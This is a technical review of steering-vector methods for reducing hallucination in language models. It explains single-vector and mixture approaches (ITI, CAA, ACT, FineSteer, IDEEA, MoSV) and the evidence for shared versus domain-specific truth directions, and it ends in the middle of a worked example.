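# Mixtures of Steering Vectors for Reducing Hallucination in Language Models

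## What steering vectors are and how they are used against hallucination

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal computations while it generates text, to push the output towards a chosen property. This does not change the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training. Steering vectors can shift the sentiment of a text or how readily a chatbot refuses requests, and since 2023 researchers have also used them to make models answer more truthfully. Early methods add the same vector to every input. Later methods store several vectors and select or blend them for each input, because several may work better than one.

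A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or unsupported. Published definitions agree on this but differ in detail. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as plausible output that is wrong or that the input does not support, while *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also includes text that contradicts itself. Experiments need a definition that is easier to check, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of where hallucinations come from, counts any answer that does not match the dataset's reference answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues read forty answers that this rule had marked as hallucinations and found only one that was essentially right.

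### What a model knows and what it says

A model can give a false answer because it never learned the fact, or despite having the fact stored in its weights. A steering vector doesn't look anything up, so it can plausibly correct an answer only when the model already has the right one stored. Even if the right answer is among several candidates, when the model has no clear preference for it, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) rates an intervention without outside knowledge as possible but unlikely to work, and suggests that the model decline to answer.

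*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge in a way that can be measured. For each question, it pairs every correct candidate answer with every wrong one and scores all the candidates using the model. The model's knowledge of the question is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scores from the model's output probabilities measure the knowledge it expresses, while scores from a probe measure the knowledge it holds internally. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally), here to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

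Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one.

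Larger models show a similar gap by a different measure. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which give the object of the fact and ask for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered. Requiring four correct answers is a demanding standard, so the models would get some of these facts right in ordinary use. Reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know, so it is an alternative to steering for reducing the same errors.

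Simhi and colleagues tested whether the effect of steering depends on the model knowing the answer. They asked three open models each trivia question six times. If all six answers were wrong, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, they asked again under other prompts, such as one demanding complete accuracy, and collected the cases where the model now failed. For example, Gemma correctly called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but switched to "pentagon" when told to be fully correct. They built a separate steering vector for each group. On the TriviaQA dataset, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and about 5–7% of the errors made from ignorance.

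The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but about four in five errors remained even among errors despite knowledge. These errors were also uncommon. For Gemma on TriviaQA, under prompts asking for truthful answers, the reported rates imply errors despite knowledge on under 3% of all questions and errors of ignorance on 29%. That split may exaggerate ignorance, since six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Gekhman and colleagues found questions where a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Such cases may account for some of the 5–7%. If the results of Calderon and colleagues carry over to everyday questions, larger models should have far more errors despite knowledge relative to errors of ignorance.

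Before steering, it would help to know which type of hallucination the model is about to produce. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports that a classifier on the model's internal states can distinguish hallucinations due to ignorance, hallucinations due to error, and correct answers, though only moderately well.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update back. This running vector is called the token's residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) closely studies steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers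 per token.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Write $x_l$ for the residual stream entering layer $l$. Head $j$ projects it into a smaller space with a matrix $P_{l,j}$, combines it with information from the other tokens (the operation $\mathrm{Att}$), and projects the result back with a matrix $Q_{l,j}$:

$$a_{l,j} = \mathrm{Att}_{l,j}(P_{l,j}\,x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{j=1}^{H} Q_{l,j}\,a_{l,j}$$

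Here $H$ is the number of heads and $a_{l,j}$ is the activation of one head. The formula leaves out the other half of the layer, a feed-forward network that adds its own output. Steering methods intervene either on the head activations $a_{l,j}$ or on the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Some mixture methods also use softmax to weight their stored steering vectors.

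The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has a sensible effect. It holds that many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun separates a weak version (some concepts lie roughly along a direction) from a strong one (nearly all do), and judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. Single-vector steering needs only the weak version to hold for truthfulness.

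### From one question to a steering vector

Take the question "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?" Run the model on the question followed by "Indian Ocean", which is true, and record an activation at the last token. Run it again with "Pacific Ocean" and record the activation at the same place. Subtracting the false one from the true one gives the difference vector for this question:

$$d_i = h(q_i, r_i^{+}) - h(q_i, r_i^{-})$$

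where $q_i$ is the question, $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the true and false answers, and $h$ is the recorded activation. Much of what the two runs share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, cancels. What remains should include whatever the model computes about truth, but it also includes plenty about the Indian and Pacific oceans. The standard remedy is to average over many questions:

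$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two questions gave difference vectors of (0.5, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Their average is (0.4, 0.1). Averaging keeps the first number, which is similar in both vectors, and mostly cancels the second, which has opposite signs. With hundreds of questions, the ocean-specific part should cancel too. The resulting average, $v$, is the single steering vector.

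Papers differ in which activations they use. Weng and colleagues allow either the last token's activation or an average over all tokens. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the mixture method ACT, averages over several true answers and several false ones for each question before subtracting.

### Two single-vector methods

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They were motivated by a 40% difference between a probe's accuracy at classifying answers as true or false and the model's accuracy at answering. That figure probably overstates the model's hidden knowledge. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on the probe's task, and as Gekhman and colleagues point out, recognising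 that an answer is wrong doesn't imply knowing the right one.

The method first has to find where in the model to steer. Li and colleagues recorded every head's activation at the last token of 5,918 question-answer pairs and trained one probe per head, of the form

$$p(a) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, a\rangle)$$

The probe multiplies the activation by learned weights $\theta$, adds up the products and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and measured accuracy on the rest. The best head reached 83.3%, while many did no better than guessing. They selected the 48 most accurate heads and left the others unchanged.

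Each chosen head then gets its own vector. One candidate was the probe's weight vector $\theta$, which points in the direction that best separates true from false. The other was the mean activation for true answers minus the mean for false ones. The difference of means worked clearly better, scoring 42.3% on True*Info, the TruthfulQA score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, compared with 34.8% for the probe weights and 30.5% without steering. Steering along a random direction gave 31.2%, so the gain doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

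During generation the method replaces each chosen activation $a$ with

$$a + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

where $v$ is the head's vector, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The same addition happens at every new token. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 15, a shift of fifteen times the ordinary spread. Since nothing in the addition depends on the input, it amounts to one constant vector per layer, and Li and colleagues showed that a user can write it permanently into the model's bias terms at almost no running cost.

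Applying the vectors to all heads instead of only the selected ones lowered the best True*Info score from 42.3% to 35.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *IDEEA*, the paper behind a later mixture method. They argue that when a head's probe does no better than chance, the direction computed for that head is noise, and adding it harms the model without making it more truthful.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) add one vector to the residual stream at one layer, without searching over heads. They add it at every token position after the user's prompt. They build the vector from two-option multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer, and the vector is the average difference in activations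 at the position of that letter. The paired prompts differ in a single token, which keeps unrelated differences small. They tried every layer and found the strongest effects near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

Hallucination was one of seven behaviours tested, using questions written by GPT-4. The hallucination vector points towards hallucination, so subtracting it should reduce false answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting it lowered the average probability of the hallucinated option from 0.54 to 0.42 over 50 held-out questions. Adding it raised the probability to 0.78, about twice as large a change. Larger multipliers made free-form text worse.

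### The general form

One formula covers these methods and, with small adjustments, the mixtures that followed:

$$h' = h + s \cdot g(h) \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(h)\,v_k$$

Here $h$ is the activation before steering, $h'$ is the activation after it, and $s$ is the steering strength. The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ form the vector set. The mixing weights $w_k(h)$ set how much each stored vector contributes for this input, and the rule that produces them is called the router. The gate $g(h)$, usually a number between 0 and 1, controls whether to steer this input and how strongly.

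Single-vector steering is the case where $K = 1$, the weight is 1 and the gate is always open. Inference-Time Intervention uses 48 vectors but still counts as single-vector steering, because each head has only one vector and receives it for every question.

The literature often uses "gating" for both the router and the gate. Weng and colleagues, for instance, have a gate function that determines when to steer and a router, called the "Attentive Gating Network", that computes mixing weights. A method with a bad gate will steer inputs that needed no correction, even if its router is good. If only the router is bad, the method will steer the right inputs in the wrong direction.

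The mixture methods use K-means clustering, which sorts vectors into $K$ groups, to get several steering vectors from one dataset. The algorithm starts from $K$ centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres, so Wang and colleagues run the algorithm ten times for IDEEA and keep the tightest grouping.

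The formula simplifies two things. First, the activation that the router and gate read may differ from the one that is changed. In FineSteer, Weng and colleagues compute both the router and the gate from a single summary of the query, then add the resulting vector at every token. Second, the router and gate may not be fully separate. In ACT, Wang and colleagues calculate a separate strength for each stored vector from a probe trained on that vector's own cluster, so each strength serves partly as router and partly as gate.

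## Why one truthfulness vector may not be enough

Averaging difference vectors into one steering vector makes sense if each of them is a shared truthfulness component plus noise from its own question. Storing several vectors makes sense if questions fall into groups and each group needs its own component. In symbols, the two possibilities are

$$d_i = t + n_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_i = t_{c(i)} + n_i$$

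where $t$ is the shared component, $c(i)$ is the group that question $i$ belongs to, and $n_i$ is whatever is particular to that question. If the first is right, splitting the questions into groups only leaves each vector with less data to average out the noise. If the second is right, the overall average is a compromise that may suit no group well.

Both predict that difference vectors will point in many directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If $n_i$ is three times as long as $t$ and unrelated from one question to the next, two difference vectors will typically have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+3^2) = 0.1$. That is close to a right angle, even though one vector would suit every question. Evidence for several vectors therefore has to show that the directions differ systematically.

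### Evidence that corrections differ

For ACT, Wang and colleagues plotted one difference vector per question for six of TruthfulQA's 38 categories, using LLaMA-7B and LLaMA 2-7B. Two categories of questions that invite confusion, one of them about people, lay close together. Categories of indexical error (mistakes about who, where or when) and of logical falsehood showed different patterns. They made the plot with t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that near neighbours stay near, and the claim that the clusters are distinct is based on the plot's appearance.

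*TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that generates a new vector for each query. It also plots each question's difference vector as an arrow, using activations from the feed-forward network at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over all tokens. The plot is reduced to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. Some arrows follow the average arrow and others don't. The paper describes most corrections as following a rough trend and many as contradicting it, but doesn't give a count of either.

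TruthFlow also acknowledges that individual difference vectors may be noisy, so it filters them, keeping only the main directions that the training questions share. This filtering makes sense if the first formula is roughly right.

For IDEEA, Wang and colleagues used PCA again to examine activations at one attention head of Llama 2 7B (layer 26, head 4). The activations for truthful answers formed several clumps. When they added one vector to all the false-answer activations, these moved into the truthful region but covered only part of it. The activations covered more of the region when they were split into two clusters and each cluster was moved separately. They report the same effect at other heads and in other models.

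One vector can be enough even if the truthful answers form several clumps, as long as the false answers form matching clumps and each lies the same distance and direction from its truthful partner. At the head Wang and colleagues plotted, the shifted answers cover only part of the truthful region, which is evidence against this. But each answer only needs to land somewhere truthful, so partial coverage matters only if the part it reaches is a bad one. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is, speculating that the clumps are confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single vector tends to push a chat model towards refusing.

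The fourth piece of evidence comes from the abstract of *Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)*, which reports that K-means clustering of difference vectors recovered the subject domains of DefAn, a factual question-answering benchmark with eight domains, without using the domain labels. This is better evidence of real groups than the plots are, because noise particular to each question would not line up with domains. However, the abstract doesn't name the model or include a measure of how closely the clusters match the domains.

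### How far to trust a two-dimensional plot

t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between groups, and with some settings it produces clumps from random data. The ACT plot is decent evidence that questions in one category have similar difference vectors. It can't show the angle between the categories' average vectors, which is what determines whether one vector could serve them all.

PCA preserves directions within the plane it keeps, but it selects that plane for its variance, not its relevance to truth. Activations vary with topic, wording and many other things. An arrow that points against the average in the plane may point the same way as the average across the thousands of dimensions that the plot leaves out.

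A plane can miss much of the signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) appended "True" or "False" to a model's own answers and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was right. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, a probe that read all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream reached 0.759. A probe that read only the two dominant directions, found with a method closely related to PCA, reached 0.585, about a third as far above chance. Probes needed about 256 directions to transfer fully to PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities.

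Telling true answers from false ones is easier than detecting whether an appended word is right, so the plots above may lose less information. The IDEEA plot should also lose less because an attention head in Llama 2 7B has only 128 dimensions. Even so, none of the three plots can show that the truthful corrections themselves, rather than everything else in the activations, point in different directions.

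### The case for one shared direction

Marks and Tegmark made an early and influential case for a general truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), they probed activations that causally influence the model's output and found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain such results. On most of the truth datasets, a classifier given only the words did about as well as chance, so wording alone does not explain the probes' results on those datasets.

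Transfer between opposite statements was less reliable. When the probe was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, its accuracy was 0.07 on Llama 2 13B, meaning it got almost every label backwards. On the 70-billion-parameter version, its accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Bürger and colleagues explained this kind of reversal in *Truth is Universal* (2024), which Poulis and colleagues re-examine. They proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. A general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in every statement, while a polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ does so for affirmative statements and flips for negated ones. Write $\tau$ for truth (+1 or −1) and $p$ for polarity (+1 for affirmative, −1 for negated). The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

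$$\tau\,(t_G + p\,t_P)$$

Subtracting false from true gives $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long and at right angles, these two difference vectors are also at right angles, and K-means would separate them into two clusters. Their average is $2t_G$, which points towards truth for both kinds of statement. A single vector can therefore work for both even when the difference vectors form clear clusters, as long as the training data is balanced. With affirmative statements only, the average would be $2(t_G + t_P)$, which is at right angles to the difference vector for negated statements.

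The size of the problem depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. A probe for simple statements about cities was near-perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it labelled almost all the negated versions backwards. By the middle layers it classified both kinds well. A method that steers at an early layer could therefore need separate vectors for statements that could share one at a later layer. The truth directions for sums and counting tasks appeared later and converged less across layers.

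Steering experiments also provide some support for a shared direction. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that steering LLaMA2-7B-Chat with vectors that Inference-Time Intervention had learned on TruthfulQA raised a multiple-choice truthfulness score from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. If the vectors were specific to the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, they shouldn't help that much with ordinary factual questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly finds that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, when both are tested on MMLU.

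### Why studies of transfer disagree

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested it on the others. Probes transferred among the factual-recall sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but not reliably to or from biology questions and mathematical problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the researchers call near-orthogonal. The term is loose here, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

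Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model contains general truth directions, directions specific to one domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, so its failure on other domains doesn't rule out a general direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, but nearly all of the probes failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

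The results of Azizian and colleagues partly fit this account, because their probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two directions function the same way, because it includes thousands of dimensions along which activations barely vary. A version that weights each dimension by its variance accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version.

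For hallucination, transfer among ordinary factual statements matters more than transfer to sycophancy, and the evidence on factual statements favours a substantial shared component. But a direction that detects falsehood well may not steer well. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along domain-specific directions and a general direction on 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

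This is the most direct evidence here that a general truth vector can be the wrong one to add. The effects are small, since an effect of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. They were also largest where the model already preferred the correct answer, so steering mostly reinforced correct answers and rarely corrected wrong ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. If so, a general direction drawn from factual data alone might do better. The experiment also doesn't show that different questions need different vectors, because they applied each domain-specific direction to every question.

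### Topic, form of answer or kind of error

ACT is meant to give different kinds of hallucination different corrections. The main objection is that clusters may track what a question is about, or what its answers look like, instead of what goes wrong. Difference vectors could have the form

$$d_i = t + u_{c(i)} + n_i$$

where $u_{c(i)}$ comes from the topic or the form of the answer. K-means would then find real groups, but their vectors would differ only in a part that has nothing to do with truth.

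Several findings support this. MoSV's clusters match topics. Azizian and colleagues found that activations separate mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer is right. Those were plain activations, and difference vectors should contain less information about the topic. But steering vectors also vary considerably with semantic context in models that take images as well as text, according to *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues suspect that IDEEA's clumps reflect assertions, hedges and refusals, which are different forms of answer.

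ACT's categories are the best candidates for kinds of error, since logical falsehoods and indexical errors are defined by the mistake. But their truthful replies also differ in form. A truthful reply to "What time is it?" has to admit to not knowing, while a truthful reply about a logical falsehood can deny it. A plot that groups questions by category doesn't separate differences in the kind of error from differences in the form of the reply.

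Topic clusters could still raise a benchmark score. Suppose the answers in one domain are all years and those in another are all names. A vector for the first domain might push the model to answer with a bare year, which could raise its exact-match score even if the vector didn't make the model's knowledge easier to reach. This is an inference, not a reported finding. The effect is more likely if the false answers in the training pairs are rambling sentences, because the vector then captures the difference in format as well as in truth. If the false answers are also years, most of the format cancels when they are subtracted from the true ones.

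To tell the two readings apart, one could build a second vector for each domain from pairs of false answers, only one of which has the expected form. These vectors would capture the form of an answer but not its truth, and the same router would use them in place of the originals. If accuracy rises as much as before, the original gain came from the form of the answers. If it doesn't, and the original vectors still help when a judge accepts correct answers in any wording, they were correcting facts.

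A further experiment could use a dataset in which every topic contains every kind of error equally often, then check whether the clusters follow topic or kind of error. The probes of Bhandari and colleagues show the value of balancing. Their labels couldn't be predicted from the question and answer alone, so a probe couldn't succeed through cues such as answer length. Compared with probes trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels, these probes had a slightly lower AUROC for Gemma 2 2B on TriviaQA, the dataset used to train both (0.759 versus 0.769), but a higher one on HaluEval, a different question set (0.745 versus 0.654). The two kinds of probe also read different token positions, so balancing may not account for the whole gain.

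Whether vectors specialize by kind of error or by topic matters most for questions outside the training topics. A vector for a kind of error could help with any subject in which that error occurs, while a vector for a topic would help little elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues trained a mixture of 16 small probes with a learned router on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did no better than one linear probe trained on the same six. That experiment concerned detection, but a router for steering vectors faces the same difficulty with new tasks.

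### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even a mixture that works well wouldn't show how the model represents truth. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector as the right one. For a small steering strength $s$, the scores $o$ that the model gives to possible next tokens change almost linearly:

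$$o(h + s v) \approx o(h) + s J v$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each score responds to a small change in each number of the activation. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. The same is true if we add any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two numbers, (0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, −5) would have the same effect even though they point more than 90 degrees apart.

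The argument is sound where such a $v_0$ exists, and Venkatesh and Kurapath try to show that real models have many. They built vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the truthfulness vector changed a text classifier's truthfulness scores for the output by about 0.09 standard deviations in both models, and they treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. Two truthfulness vectors from different extraction methods had cosine similarities of 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen, yet their effects differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

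These results are weaker than they look. Adding a vector of length one to a much longer vector hardly changes it, and two vectors also count as equivalent if neither has much effect. The classifier rates how a text reads and doesn't check its facts. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared next-token scores directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. If the vectors were equivalent, adding the perpendicular one would barely have changed the scores. For truthfulness, it moved them by 118 units in Qwen and 121 in Llama, compared with 113 and 206 for steering itself.

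They point out that the change was smaller than when they replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacement moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does, so the ratio of the two changes would be near 0.71 even if every direction mattered equally. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so only Llama's were clearly lower.

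In another experiment, the difference for truthfulness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to a noisy classifier, but noise increases the standard deviation, which should make the measured difference smaller.

Still, vectors that look quite different can have similar effects on a coarse measure of behaviour. Braun found the same in Llama 2 7B Chat, where vectors built from different styles of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour. This weakens the geometric case for mixtures, because two clusters' vectors may differ mainly in components that hardly affect the output. Braun's other main result favours mixtures, though. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose difference vectors agreed more closely, so grouping similar vectors might help.

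The choice of vector can matter even though many equivalent vectors exist. When MoSV's vectors were assigned to prompts at random instead of by the learned router, accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model. The stored vectors were therefore not interchangeable, at least on that benchmark, whether the differences between them related to truth, topic or form.

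## Building the set of vectors

The mixture methods all start from activations on truthful and false answers, but they differ in what they group and what they keep from each group.

### Several probes on the same data

*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to represent truthfulness with more than one direction. It trained several probes at each attention head, all on the same activations rather than on separate groups, and pushed the probes to point in different directions.

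Li and colleagues had recorded training activations from each attention head only at the last token of a complete answer. Chen and colleagues' first change was to cut each answer at a random point and record activations at the last remaining token, a technique they call Random Peek. Steering acts on every token the model generates, so activations from the middle of an answer are more like the ones the vector will later change.

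They then trained the probes at each head one after another, minimising

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} |\langle \theta_i, \theta_j\rangle| + \mu L_2$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications. The second penalises overlap between the weight vectors of any two probes, and is zero when they are all at right angles. The third keeps the weights small. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the probes can still overlap a little if that makes them more accurate. The main experiments used three probes per head, in the 48 heads whose first probe was most accurate.

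Finally, they merged the three probes into a single vector per head:

$$\Theta = e^{-1}\theta_1 + e^{-2}\theta_2 + e^{-3}\theta_3$$

The weights are about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. If the probes have equal length and are exactly at right angles, the merged vector is only about 21 degrees from the first probe. Every input receives the same merged vector, so Truth Forest is a single-vector method with a more elaborate way of computing the vector.

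Most of the improvement came from where Chen and colleagues sampled the activations (Random Peek), and the extra directions added little. In LLaMA-7B, True\*Info was 29.6% without steering, 36.7% with the orthogonal probes alone, 49.7% with Random Peek alone and 50.2% with both. A difference of means, computed with Random Peek, reached 63.2% with one direction per head, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more.

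### Grouping questions by their corrections

ACT groups questions by their difference vectors. Wang and colleagues compute one difference vector per question, from an average of 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers. K-means then splits these vectors into $C$ clusters, which gives $C$ lists of questions.

One might expect the average of each cluster to become a steering vector, but ACT uses the difference vectors only for sorting. It returns to the individual answers in each cluster and trains a new probe at every head to tell the truthful ones from the false ones. Four fifths of the answers are for training and the rest for measuring accuracy. For each cluster, ACT keeps the 24 most accurate heads and uses the probe's weights as the vector:

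$$v_{c,l,h} = \begin{cases}\theta_{c,l,h} & \text{if head } (l,h) \text{ is among the 24 best for cluster } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With three clusters, ACT stores 72 vectors of 128 numbers each for LLaMA-7B. The clusters can differ both in which heads they steer and in the direction they steer them. If two clusters select the same head, that head has two vectors.

Using probe weights is surprising, because Li and colleagues had found that a difference of means steers better. It also did better in the ACT experiments with one vector per head, where it gave a True\*Info score of 29.9%, compared with 27.6% for probe weights. A probe gives less weight to dimensions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. That helps it classify, but the resulting direction may not be the one along which false answers differ most from true ones. Wang and colleagues mention the difference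 of means as an alternative but use probe weights by default. One advantage of probe weights is that they can also be used to measure how truthful an activation already looks, which ACT needs to set the steering strength.

In FineSteer, the cluster averages themselves become steering vectors. Weng and colleagues work at a single layer of the residual stream, such as layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They scale every difference vector to length one before clustering, which makes K-means group by direction. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one,

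$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so the distance between them depends only on the angle. Without scaling, K-means might separate long vectors from short ones that point the same way. The paper's pseudocode leaves the scaling out, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

The cluster averages, called prototypes, stay fixed from then on. A prototype is the same for every question in its cluster, so FineSteer adds a finer adjustment. It applies PCA to the difference vectors and keeps the first 10 to 15 principal components, $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The steering vector for a query $q$ is

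$$v(q) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j(q)\,c_j + \sum_{m=1}^{n} b_m(q)\,u_m$$

where $c_j$ are the prototypes, $w_j(q)$ are the mixing weights, and a small neural network predicts the amounts $b_m(q)$ from the query's activation. Training adjusts the router and this network so that $v(q)$ comes close to the question's own difference vector.

The two sums overlap. If the clusters are far apart, the directions that separate them have high variance, so PCA keeps those directions. The second sum could therefore have much of the same effect as switching between prototypes. Weng and colleagues tested the design by replacing both sums with one global vector. That test can't show whether the prototypes add anything to the principal components. They did find that performance was stable across the numbers of components they tried.

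The mixing weights are positive and sum to one, so a blend of prototypes made from scaled vectors has a length of at most one. The paper defines the training target as the unscaled difference vector. If these difference vectors are much longer than one, the principal components have to supply most of the steering vector.

*Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* also applies K-means to contrastive activations. The version with reported results is called MoSV-K8, presumably because it has eight clusters. The abstract doesn't specify the layer, the number of training pairs, how the method turns a cluster into a vector, how the router learns, or why there are eight clusters. If the researchers chose eight to fit DefAn's eight domains, the match between clusters and domains is partly due to the domain labels.

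Another option is to group questions by meaning. Yin and colleagues do this for models that take both images and text, storing one difference vector per group. The right group for a new question is easy to find because the question's meaning is available before the model answers. However, similar questions may need different corrections.

### Grouping truthful and false answers separately

IDEEA doesn't compute a difference vector for each question. At each head, Wang and colleagues put the activations for truthful answers in one pool and those for false answers in another, and run K-means on each pool with the same number of clusters, $n$. This gives $n$ truthful centres $C_i^{+}$ and $n$ false centres $C_j^{-}$. A steering vector runs from a false centre to a truthful one:

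$$v^{j,i} = C_i^{+} - C_j^{-}$$

There are $n^2$ such vectors. IDEEA keeps $n$ of them, chosen so that each centre belongs to exactly one. Of the $n!$ ways to do this, it selects the one whose vectors agree most in direction:

$$V^{*} = \arg\max_{V} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} \frac{v^i \cdot v^j}{\|v^i\|\,\|v^j\|}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity of two of the chosen vectors.

Suppose a head has two numbers per activation, with truthful centres at (3, 1) and (1, 4) and false centres at (1, 0) and (0, 3). There are two possible pairings:

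| Pairing | Steering vectors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → (3, 1) and (0, 3) → (1, 4) | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) → (1, 4) and (0, 3) → (3, 1) | (0, 4) and (3, −2) | −0.55 |

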